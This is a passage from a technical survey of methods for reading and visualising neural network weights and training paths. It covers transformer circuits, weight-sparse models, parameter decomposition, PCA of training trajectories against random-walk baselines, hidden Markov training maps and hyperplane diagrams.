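$$(W_Qx_t)\cdot(W_Kx_s)=x_t^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_s,$$

and the higher the score, the more of the earlier token's information it adds to the current token. That information is $W_OW_Vx_s$.

$W_Q$ is hard to read alone because it could have been very different in an equally good model. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^{-1})^{\top}W_K$ leaves every score unchanged. This gives infinitely many equivalent networks, compared with the large but finite number from reordering hidden units, and most of them mix the rows of $W_Q$. The products $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and $W_OW_V$ are the same in all of them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced these products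 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the *QK circuit*, which determines where a head takes information from, and the *OV circuit*, which determines what the head does with that information. Many newer models rotate the queries and keys relative to each other by an angle that depends on the distance between the tokens. This rules out most choices of $M$, but it also makes the QK product different at every distance.

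Multiplying each product by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions gives two tables with one row and one column per token. According to a review of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, each table is about 50,000 by 50,000, which would fill some 300 screens at one pixel per entry. Readers therefore look up the largest entries, which describe patterns such as "if token A appeared earlier and token B is current, token C becomes more likely". They can also summarise the OV table by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that a head makes a set of tokens more likely after taking information from that same set, so many positive eigenvalues are a sign of copying. The token labels fit heads in the first layer well, but they fit later heads less well because the residual stream there also contains what the layers in between have added.

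### Training with most weights at zero

*Superposition* makes the weights of large models even harder to read. Networks pack many features into shared units, so one weight can take part in several unrelated computations. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still calls weights the most natural global components of a network, because they describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context.

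Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to avoid the problem by training transformers with very few connections. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at each step of the computation. The models typically had eight layers and were trained on Python code.

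To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, an optimiser searched for the smallest set of *nodes* (hidden units, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) that could still do the task. It froze every other node at its average activation. The target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of roughly 86% on the right answer. An *edge* is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

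The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, so one diagram can show every connection. Like the bond diagrams of 1989, it uses red for positive weights and blue for negative ones. It works as follows:

1. In the first layer of hidden units, one unit is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
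2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit's signal as its key, so its score is high for the opening mark. It uses the second unit's signal as its value and adds it to the last token.
3. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the diagram leaves out 32 that this task doesn't need. Drawings of other circuits leave out more. A simplified drawing of the circuit that counts nested brackets has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the components it shows have 283 edges in total, and the parts it omits have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

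Still, the bracket drawing led to a correct prediction. In the circuit, an attention head estimates how deeply the brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all preceding tokens. In a very long list, the opening brackets are a smaller share of the tokens, so the average falls and the model should close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

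Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing the circuit badly damaged it. Gao and colleagues warn that such tests imperfectly measure whether a circuit matches the model's computation. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the model computes.

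Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

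To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect.

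The follow-ups so far work at a similar or smaller scale. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses five-layer models trained on very simple stories. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models with 415.7 million parameters but sets at most 90% of the weights to zero, so at least about 42 million remain nonzero.

### Labels for single weights

When a network has so few connections, one can try to label its individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One rule was "the current token is *import* or *from*".

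To test a rule $f$, they kept the weight at zero except where the rule holds. If $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight always at zero and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored where the rule holds, then

$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

A good rule has a recovery near 1, and its opposite has one near 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required at least 0.75 for the rule and at most 0.25 for its opposite, and rejected rules that held for more than half of all tokens. They then checked each rule on ten fresh samples of text.

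| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 0.4% |

The percentages vary by up to about 30 points on a looser version of the test, depending on which language model writes the rules, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Even in the best model, most non-zero weights have no reliable rule. Some of them may have a role that the rules can't express, because nearly all the rules concern the current token and its immediate neighbours. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

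One hidden unit in the sparse code model detects numbers, judging by its activations. Labels on its weights can add detail, because each of its nine non-zero input weights has its own rule, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A diagram of the unit can therefore label each incoming line with its rule.

### Splitting up the weights of an existing model

*Parameter decomposition* starts from a trained model. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat the whole network as one vector in weight space and look for simpler vectors that add up to it, only a few of which should be needed for each input. Their method was hard to scale, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses a different method to look for such components.

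Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top},$$

where $V_c$ is a list with one number for each input and $U_c$ a list with one number for each output. The symmetry network of 1986 gives an idea of what one part looks like. The weights into its second hidden unit are almost exactly those into the first with the signs reversed, so the list of six weights and the pair (1, −1) reproduce nearly all twelve.

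A second network estimates how necessary each part is for each token. Training requires that removing the unnecessary parts, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the model's output almost unchanged. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible. This makes the second network less likely to rate two parts as unnecessary only because they cancel each other.

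The 24 matrices split into about 10,000 parts in use. Processing a token requires 205 of them on average. Many have a recognisable role. For example, one part of a key matrix responds to the word "it", and another to punctuation and spaces.

The decomposition makes attention's QK product small enough to draw. In the model's second layer, the query matrix has 15 parts in use and the key matrix has 48, which gives 720 pairs to plot, compared with almost 590,000 weights in each matrix. For each head, Bushnaq and colleagues draw one curve per pair, showing how strongly the pair raises or lowers the attention score at each distance between tokens. One pair stands out for its strong effect at short distances in several heads. Removing the query part of that pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. A diagram with one box per head would split this mechanism across several boxes.

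The decomposition loses some of the model's ability. With all the parts included, the loss rises only from 2.71 to 2.72. With only the parts that the second network labels necessary, it rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached about the same loss after 8% to 12% of its training computation. The parts labelled unnecessary are not always safe to remove. When the optimiser had 160 steps instead of 20 to find a damaging combination, the output no longer resembled the original model's.

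Each part still involves every input and output of its matrix. Even in the smallest matrices, which have 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a wiring diagram of a single part would take 1,536 lines. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) limit the number of lines by approximating a matrix as a product $AB$ in which both factors are mostly zeros. Each unit between the factors then has only a few lines in and a few out. In tests on single matrices from GPT-2 and larger models, their method reproduced a behaviour with fewer lines than the methods they compared it with, and fitting the factors took less than 1% as much data. Replacing all 48 attention and hidden-layer matrices of GPT-2 Small also worked, once they had fine-tuned the remaining values. A variant needs only the weights and no data, which would make it practical to apply to every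 checkpoint of a training run.

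## Plotting the path of the weights during training

A Hinton diagram or a circuit drawing shows the weights at one checkpoint. The simplest picture of training plots each weight's value against the number of updates, with one line per weight. This works for the symmetry network, but the family-tree network would already need hundreds of lines.

One option is to plot only a few weights. In *In situ TensorView*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2018) used three arbitrarily chosen weights as the coordinates of a point in space, which traced a coloured path during training. Their network classified handwritten digits and trained for 44,000 updates. All four paths they show are nearly straight for the first 100 to 200 updates and then wander. When they set the learning rate (the step size $\varepsilon$) to 0.05 instead of 0.001, the path was very straight and the network stopped learning, so a user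 could spot the bad setting from the plot.

Chen and colleagues also saw a staircase in one path and thought the network might have jumped from near one local minimum of the error to near another. Three weights are too few to show this, because a local minimum is a point in the space of all the weights, and the first layer alone has 144.

### A spoke for each weight

The *trajectory diagram*, which Wejchert and Tesauro introduced in 1989 alongside the bond diagram, uses every weight. Each weight has its own spoke, a direction radiating from the centre of the page. The program treats the weight as an arrow of that length along its spoke (backwards if the weight is negative), adds up all the arrows, and plots a dot where the sum ends. If the spoke of weight $i$ is at angle $\phi_i$, the dot is at

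$$p=\sum_i w_i\,(\cos\phi_i,\ \sin\phi_i).$$

As training changes the weights, the dot moves and leaves a trail. Its colour shows the network's error at that moment.

Different sets of weights can put the dot in the same place. With four evenly spaced spokes, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the formula becomes $p=(w_1-w_3,\ w_2-w_4)$. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 1, 0) both put the dot at (1, 0). Adding the same amount to two weights on opposite spokes never moves the dot, so it can stay in place while the weights change. Wejchert and Tesauro acknowledged that the position is ambiguous with more than two weights, and used the diagram mainly to compare paths.

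They drew one for each of the two hidden units in their symmetry network, with six spokes for the six inputs. In successful runs, the two paths either matched or went in opposite directions. The weights from the 1986 symmetry network fit the opposite-direction pattern. On six evenly spaced spokes, the weights into hidden unit 1 put its dot 14.2 from the centre along the second spoke, and the weights into hidden unit 2 put its dot 14.1 from the centre in the opposite direction. A unit whose only connection was a weight of 14.2 from input 2 would have its dot in the same place as hidden unit 1, even though it would ignore the other five inputs. Units with matching paths can also solve the task, but only if they have different thresholds, which this diagram doesn't show.

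In most of the failed runs, one hidden unit took a normal path while the other set off early in a completely different direction. Some of the second unit's weights had the wrong sign, and training could not correct them. This agrees with the animated bond diagrams, which showed that the signs settle early. Wejchert and Tesauro suggested starting both units in the right directions, though they did not report trying it.

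### Letting the path choose the axes

The spokes amount to two fixed directions in weight space, chosen without knowing where training will go. A fixed direction usually captures a fair amount of the movement when there are six weights, but almost none when there are millions. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) explain this with the typical cosine of the angle between two random directions in $n$ dimensions, which is roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. This is about a third for six weights and 0.00016 for the 25 million weights of ResNet-50. When they plotted training along two random directions, they had to zoom in enormously to see any motion, and the motion looked aimless.

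They also criticise an earlier method by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who used the line from the starting weights to the final weights as one axis and a random direction as the other, because the path moves so little along the random axis that it looks straight whatever its real shape.

PCA avoids this by choosing the directions in which the checkpoints spread out most. In *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA*, Lorch (2016) saved the weights of a small image classifier every five updates as it trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Lorch computed the first 12 principal components of the 1,000 checkpoints and plotted the path on two or three of them at a time. Some plots used the test loss as a third axis.

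In every successful run, the first component changed steadily in one direction, while the second rose and then fell, usually peaking about halfway through. Other components often traced circles or *Lissajous curves*, the looping figures that a point makes when its horizontal and vertical positions oscillate at different rates. Lorch took these for real oscillations and suggested a connection with momentum, the practice of adding part of each weight change to the next one, because in theory momentum can make the weights swing around a minimum.

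### Whether there are too many weights

The number of weights matters less for PCA than the 2025 ICLR Blogposts tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* suggests. The tutorial says that one can't simply run PCA on weights because there are typically too many, but a path has far fewer checkpoints than weights. Just as two points lie on a line and three on a plane, a hundred checkpoints span at most 99 dimensions, and PCA can ignore all the others.

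To see why the matrix of checkpoints by checkpoints from the first section, $\hat X\hat X^{\top}$, is enough, suppose that a list $u$ of length 1, with one number per checkpoint, satisfies

$$\hat X\hat X^{\top}u=\lambda u.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\hat X^{\top}$ gives

$$\hat X^{\top}\hat X\,(\hat X^{\top}u)=\lambda\,(\hat X^{\top}u),$$

so $\hat X^{\top}u$ is one of the PCA directions. The positions of the checkpoints along that direction are simply $\sqrt{\lambda}\,u$. Anyone who only wants the plot can therefore take it from the matrix of checkpoints by checkpoints and never compute a direction in weight space.

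Each entry of that matrix is the dot product of two checkpoints, calculated by multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. A program can do this one layer at a time and keep a running total. For a hundred checkpoints of ResNet-50, the matrix has 5,050 different entries, which require about 126 billion multiplications in total. An ordinary computer can manage this.

Lorch ran exact PCA on 1,000 checkpoints of 145,578 weights each in one to two minutes, and a faster approximate method produced the same visual features. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein called direct PCA infeasible for ResNet-50, but they were working with 1,500 checkpoints at a time (about 150 gigabytes at four bytes per number). Before running PCA, they reduced each checkpoint to 30,000 numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves dot products. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu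 and colleagues, 2026) applied a close relative of PCA to 500 checkpoints of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, handling each weight matrix separately.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. At two bytes per number, those 500 checkpoints of the largest model would take up 8 terabytes.

### Contours under the path

A path drawn this way shows where the weights went, but not why. Many plots therefore add contours of the loss, like height lines under a hiking route. Li and colleagues take the final weights $\theta^*$ as the origin and the first two PCA directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ as axes. At each point of a grid they build a network with the corresponding weights and measure its loss over the data set:

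$$f(\alpha,\beta)=L(\theta^*+\alpha v_1+\beta v_2).$$

A grid of 50 by 50 points means testing 2,500 networks, nearly all of which never occurred in training.

Li and colleagues plotted paths for a nine-layer classifier of CIFAR-10 images. At first the paths cross the contours at right angles, as expected if every update went straight downhill. In runs with weight decay and small batches (few images per update), the path later turns almost parallel to the contours and circles the final weights. When the learning rate drops, the path bends sharply and falls towards the minimum.

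However, the real path does not lie in the plane of the contours. The dots are projections of the checkpoints onto that plane, so the loss at a dot can differ greatly from the loss of its checkpoint. Suppose the loss is $x^2+y^2+100z^2$ and the plot shows the plane $z=0$. A checkpoint at (1, 0, 0.5) has a loss of 26, but its dot is on the contour for 1. The 1989 trajectory diagram and Lorch's plots avoided this problem by showing the error of the actual network, the diagram with the colour of each dot and Lorch's plots with a third axis.

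The apparent shape of the loss also depends on the scale of the weights, which a ReLU network can change without changing its behaviour. If the weights are small, a step of a given length changes the network more, so the loss looks steeper. For plots along random directions, Li and colleagues correct this by scaling each filter's part of the direction to the same length as the filter. They also warn that the full loss may not be bowl-shaped even if its two-dimensional plot is a smooth bowl. A bump in the plot is enough to prove that the full loss isn't bowl-shaped.

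### A random walk looks organised too

In the plots by Li and colleagues, two directions account for between 40% and 90% of the variance in the path, and they conclude that training follows a very low-dimensional path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what PCA would show if the weights moved at random, which one needs to know to judge this conclusion.

In a random walk, every position is the previous one plus a new random step:

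$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\xi_t.$$

Let the steps have a typical length of 1. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost exactly at right angles, so their dot product is close to 0. The dot product of a step with itself is close to 1. The positions after $s$ and $t$ steps are sums of steps, and the steps they share are the first $s$ or the first $t$, whichever is fewer. Their dot product is therefore close to $\min(s,t)$. For four steps, the matrix of checkpoints by checkpoints, before subtracting the mean, is

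$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&2&2&2\\1&2&3&3\\1&2&3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is the same for every four-step random walk, whatever directions the steps took, so PCA plots of these walks will all look nearly the same.

The rest of the derivation uses the inverse of the matrix. Apart from one corner, it has 2 along the diagonal, −1 on either side and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by a list $u$ gives $2u_t-u_{t-1}-u_{t+1}$ at each position. For the cosine $u_t=\cos(\pi kt/n)$, where $n$ is the number of steps, this comes to

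$$2\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi k}{n}\right)u_t,$$

which is the same cosine multiplied by a constant. In a long walk, the edges hardly matter and subtracting the mean leaves these cosines in place. So they are the lists $u$ that PCA is looking for, and the variance along component $k$ is proportional to

$$\lambda_k=\frac{1}{2\left(1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right)}\approx\frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, so the share of component $k$ is

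$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first component accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. The first two together account for 76% (about 80% in the paper's text), so a walk that moves in a new dimension at every step looks almost two-dimensional.

The plotted path is also smooth. The position along component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)/k$. The position along the first component moves steadily from one end to the other, and the position along the second turns back halfway through. Plotting the two against each other gives a parabola, because $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$. Lorch found this pattern in every successful run. Other pairs of components give Lissajous curves, so those curves are not evidence that the weights oscillate.

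Repeating the analysis on only the first half of the run can distinguish a real oscillation from one that PCA creates. In the formula, component $k$ goes through $k/2$ cycles over whatever stretch of training the plot covers, so halving the stretch halves the period of an oscillation that PCA creates, while a real one keeps its period.

The 76% is well inside the range Li and colleagues reported, so their percentages alone don't show that training is unusually low-dimensional. In their runs at the bottom of the range, the variation is spread over more dimensions than in a random walk with equal steps. The comparison is approximate because they cut the learning rate several times during training, which made the steps smaller.

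### What drift and minima change

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared the theory with two real models. The first was a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, which trained for 10,000 steps and reached only 29% accuracy. The second was a version of ResNet-50, which trained for 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and reached 71%. For ResNet-50, they analysed the first, middle and last 1,500 steps separately, and then the whole run at intervals of 100 steps.

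In the middle of training, ResNet-50's paths looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component held more variance, especially towards the end of training. They describe the result as a random walk with a large *drift*, the same movement added to every step. In their analysis, the first component of a long walk with constant drift follows the direction of the drift, and the others behave like those of an ordinary random walk.

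Even a slight drift has a large effect because it accumulates, while random steps mostly fail to reinforce one another. If the drift per step is $\mu$ times as long as the random part, the same sums as above give its direction a share of approximately

$$\frac{\mu^2n}{\mu^2n+2}.$$

With $\mu=0.1$ and 1,500 steps, this is 88%. About 99% of each step's squared length is random, yet a PCA plot would make the path look nearly straight. A dominant first component is good evidence that the weights kept moving in some direction, but weak evidence that individual updates pointed mostly in that direction.

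*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) studies networks that learn to satisfy a physical equation. In one training path, the first principal component explains 79.7% of the variance and the second explains 12.5%, or 62% of the remainder. That is close to the 61% expected for a random walk with drift. This single ratio isn't conclusive, but it gives no reason to look for structure beyond a steady direction.

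The linear classifier behaved differently. By the middle of training, most of its later components held similar amounts of variance, as they do when a random walk feels a pull towards a minimum. In such a walk, each step also moves the weights a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back to the minimum:

$$x_t=(1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1}+\xi_t.$$

The walk starts at the minimum and at first spreads out as if there were no pull. After roughly $1/(2\alpha)$ steps (for small $\alpha$), the pull balances the spreading, and the weights then wander around a sphere centred on the minimum. In a high-dimensional space they practically never return to the centre. With $\alpha=0.001$, the sphere has a radius of about 22 step lengths.

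A real loss is steeper in some directions than in others, and the weights reach this balance first in the steep directions. They keep spreading along the flat directions, which eventually dominate the PCA plot. So the plot's main axes can be the directions in which moving the weights changes the loss least.

The random-walk shapes are so common that a bend in a PCA path needs support from another measurement. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) faces the same problem when it applies PCA to the outputs of models during training instead of their weights. It treats the trend in one of its plots as meaningful only because a separate measure of the loss also shows it.

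### Paths that beat the baseline

A fair baseline should also have the same step sizes as the real run. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) uses a random walk that shuffles the lengths of the actual steps and gives each step a random direction. The paper tracks artificial token vectors, which an optimiser adjusts until a language model can reproduce a text from them, but the same method would work for weights. With models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real paths needed 82% to 89% as many components as the random walk to explain 99% of the variance, so most of their apparent simplicity would also appear in a random walk. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the real path needed more components than the random walk.

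Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, also compared weight paths with a random walk. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Xu trained small transformers on arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and dividing by 97, and saved their attention matrices every 100 steps. The first component of each path accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance. That is 5 to 20 standard deviations above Xu's random-walk baseline, so chance does not explain the concentration. But Xu calls the paths "essentially one-dimensional", which seems too strong, since in theory the first component of a random walk already accounts for 61% of the variance.

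In a further experiment, Xu allowed updates only along 16 directions taken from an earlier path. None of the 12 runs learned to generalise, and neither did any run with 16 random directions. This shows only that 16 directions are too few, not that the path's own directions are special. The path's 16 directions also all lie in the attention matrices, so restricting updates to them froze every other weight in the network.

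When Xu only weakened the updates outside a chosen set of directions, grokking was delayed by up to 600 to 800 steps if the directions came from the path, but its timing changed by less than 50 steps if they were random. Xu takes this as evidence that specific directions matter. However, the random version may be a poor control because it shrinks almost the whole gradient by the same factor, and Xu's optimiser, AdamW, rescales its steps in a way that largely cancels such a change.

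Rebuilding a network from components of its path is a more direct test, because it measures behaviour instead of variance. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) does this for grokking models with up to 2.2 million parameters. The final model kept 95% of its accuracy with two to six components, but some models needed more than 30 to keep 99%, mainly because of a single task. Components with very little variance can therefore still affect what the network does.

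### Predicting the rest of a run

Wei and colleagues predicted checkpoints that training had not yet reached. They studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes correct ones more likely. They subtracted the starting weights from all 500 checkpoints of a run, then found the main direction of change for each weight matrix. Keeping only that direction preserved nearly all of the model's improvement.

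The position along this direction also grew almost linearly with training. For most matrices, a straight line fitted it with an $R^2$ above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. A random walk would give almost as high an $R^2$, so this is not strong evidence of a steady path. Wei and colleagues measure changes from the starting weights without subtracting the mean. With this method, a random walk's position along its main direction follows $\sin(\pi t/2n)$ at step $t$ of $n$, and a straight line fits that curve with an $R^2$ of about 0.96.

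Their prediction test is much more convincing, because the future steps of a random walk are unpredictable. They found the main directions from the first 15% or 20% of training, extended each line to the end of the run, and tested the resulting model on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Before training | Full run | Predicted along main directions | Predicted from two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
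| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 87.2% |

The last column shows the results of a simpler method that extends a straight line through two checkpoints. It does nearly as well for two of the models, so most of the success comes from the weights continuing in roughly the same direction. Finding the main direction first removes some of the noise. Adding more components did not improve the predictions.

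*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar, nearly linear movement. These results come from a short final stage of training that starts from a capable model, so they are weak evidence about *pretraining*, the much longer stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

There is less evidence of simple structure in pretraining. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines the matrix that turns a model's last activation vector into a score for each token, using one row of weights per token. A single set of 256 directions, shared by all checkpoints, explained 41% of the variance among these rows in a model with 160 million parameters and 23% in one with a billion. These figures aren't directly comparable with the measurements above, because each point here is one token's row at one checkpoint rather than a whole checkpoint. Still,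 they show that a fixed, fairly small set of directions can miss most of the variation in a matrix during pretraining.

A path can also be simple when the weights at its end are not. Suppose a matrix starts at all zeros and moves in a straight line until it has ones along its diagonal. The path has a single direction, but the final matrix has the highest possible *rank*, so no product of two narrower matrices can reproduce it. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) also distinguishes the path from its end in small networks. Its measure of how concentrated the learning was differed between tasks, but the corresponding measure for the final change in the output weights was similar.

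*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) presents a theorem about a simplified case, deep networks without nonlinear functions. If the table of target outputs has a low rank $r$, the updates to each weight matrix stay within small subspaces of $2r$ dimensions throughout training. Ordinary networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, but it shows that a path can be confined to a small subspace for reasons unrelated to PCA.

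### Sorting checkpoints into phases

Another approach is to summarise each checkpoint with a small set of statistics, which doesn't preserve the geometry of weight space. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculate 14 such statistics, including the average size of the weights, their mean and variance, and the spread of each matrix's singular values (which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions). They then z-score each statistic over the run.

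Reordering the hidden units leaves most of these numbers unchanged, which makes it possible to compare runs that began from different random weights. A PCA plot of several such runs, by contrast, would mix real differences with differences in the order of the units. Rescaling a ReLU unit can still change the numbers.

Next, Hu and colleagues fit a *hidden Markov model* to the statistics from 40 runs. This model assumes that training is always in one of a few states, and that the next state depends only on the current one. The states are "hidden" in the sense that nobody observes them directly, and they have nothing to do with hidden units. In state $k$, the z-scored statistics $\tilde z_t$ of a checkpoint follow a normal distribution with its own mean and covariance:

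$$\tilde z_t\mid s_t=k\ \sim\ N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

The fitting procedure estimates these distributions and the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Hu and colleagues choose the number of states with a criterion that rewards a good fit to held-out runs and penalises extra states.

They draw the result as a *training map*, with a circle for each state and arrows for the transitions that occurred. Labels on the arrows give the statistics that changed most. In their map for a one-layer transformer learning addition with remainders, all runs start in state 1 and reach low loss in state 3. Some go there directly, while others pass through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2, and take longer. When a run leaves state 1 on the direct route, the overall size of the weights falls by 1.68 standard deviations. On the slower routes it falls by 0.59 or 2.08, so both smaller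 and larger drops went with slower learning.

States such as 2 and 5 are *detours*. Some runs skip them, and runs that spend more time in them take longer to learn the task. Hu and colleagues identify detours with a linear regression that uses the share of a run's checkpoints in each state to predict how long the run takes to learn the task.

| Task | Shape of the map | $R^2$ of the regression |
|---|---|---|
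| Addition with remainders | Forks | 0.977 |
| The same, with more stable training | Single line | 0.514 |
| Three relevant bits among 40 | Forks | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Single line | 0.094 |
| The same, with less stable training | Forks | 0.905 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Single line | 0.049 |

The high values are less impressive than they look. Hu and colleagues point out that the regression uses the complete run, so it is not a forecast. A run that learns late also necessarily spends a larger share of its checkpoints in the states before success, which accounts for part of the relationship.

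The experiments with stability are stronger evidence that the maps reflect something real. All 40 runs of an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs followed the same sequence of states. When Hu and colleagues removed two design features known to stabilise training, the map forked at the start. Most runs took the fast branch first, which had an average learning time of 3,530 steps. The slow branch, taken by 12 of the 40 runs, averaged 7,260. For addition, they did the opposite, restoring a stabilising layer and using smaller batches. The network then learned about 30 times faster and the forks disappeared.

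The ICLR Blogposts tutorial applies this method to one grokking run. The hidden Markov model finds three phases, which roughly match memorising, generalising and settling down, even though its input contains weight statistics but no losses. For PCA, the tutorial uses the losses on a fixed set of examples instead of the weights. The path turns exactly where the validation loss drops to zero. A random walk also produces a turn, but the independent loss curve helps to rule out that explanation here.

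Researchers have started to use training maps for language models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) computes the same kind of statistics during pretraining, identifies five states, and uses them to compare orderings of the training data. The cost of many runs seriously limits this approach, because 40 runs are easy with a one-layer transformer but unaffordable with a large model.

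The map also can't show a change that leaves all the chosen statistics the same. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) avoids hand-picked statistics by fitting a hidden Markov model to compressed weights, after aligning the networks so that their units correspond. The sequence is a series of classifiers, each trained separately on data from a later period than the last, rather than a single training run. The classifiers generalised better to periods that shared their state than to periods across a state boundary.

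## Displaying the activations of units and layers

The weights at a checkpoint determine how each unit responds to any input, but they don't show the response itself. For a network with two inputs, a single picture can show a unit's response to every possible input, because the inputs form a plane.

### Lines across the input plane

A hidden unit switches between off and on where its weighted sum is zero:

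$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b=0.$$

This is the equation of a straight line. A *hyperplane diagram* shows one such line for each hidden unit (a hyperplane is the equivalent of a line when there are more than two inputs). The lines cut the plane into cells, and every input in a cell turns on the same units. Three lines make at most 7 cells, and 50 lines make at most 1,276. S-shaped units turn on gradually, so the web page *neural network pictures* describes each unit as a soft indicator of the side on which an input lies.

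Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, used this kind of diagram to show a network failing to learn which of two interleaved spirals a point belongs to. They drew the network's 50 hidden units as lines and its output as shades of grey, before and after training. Many arrangements of 50 lines would solve the task, but training ended in a poor one. Even with 60 hidden units, none of ten runs from random weights learned all 194 training points. A network with 50 hidden units came much closer to learning them all when it started with lines spread evenly at random and output weights that suited those lines. The difficulty was therefore probably in moving the lines into place, rather than in having too few lines.

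Redrawing the lines during training animates the diagram. Pratt did this in *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks* to explain why a network sometimes learns slowly when it starts from the weights of a network trained on a related task. In an example with three hidden units, one line barely moved, and training took about 3,100 epochs, compared with about 600 from random weights.

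The stuck unit had large weights, which the diagram doesn't show. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by 10 leaves its line in the same place, but an update of the same size then turns the line much less. Adding 0.1 to one of two weights turns the line by 2.7° if both were 1, but by only 0.3° if both were 10. The updates also become smaller, because for an S-shaped unit they contain the factor $y(1-y)$, the slope of the output curve. An input that gives a weighted sum of 1 before scaling gives 10 afterwards, and the factor drops from 0.197 to 0.00005.

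Pratt shrank the weights of unhelpful lines without moving the lines, and the same example then took 390 epochs. Shrinking all the weights would not have worked, because lines in useful positions tend to drift away unless their weights are large. On six of the seven tasks tested, networks that started with weights set this way learned significantly faster than networks that started with random weights.

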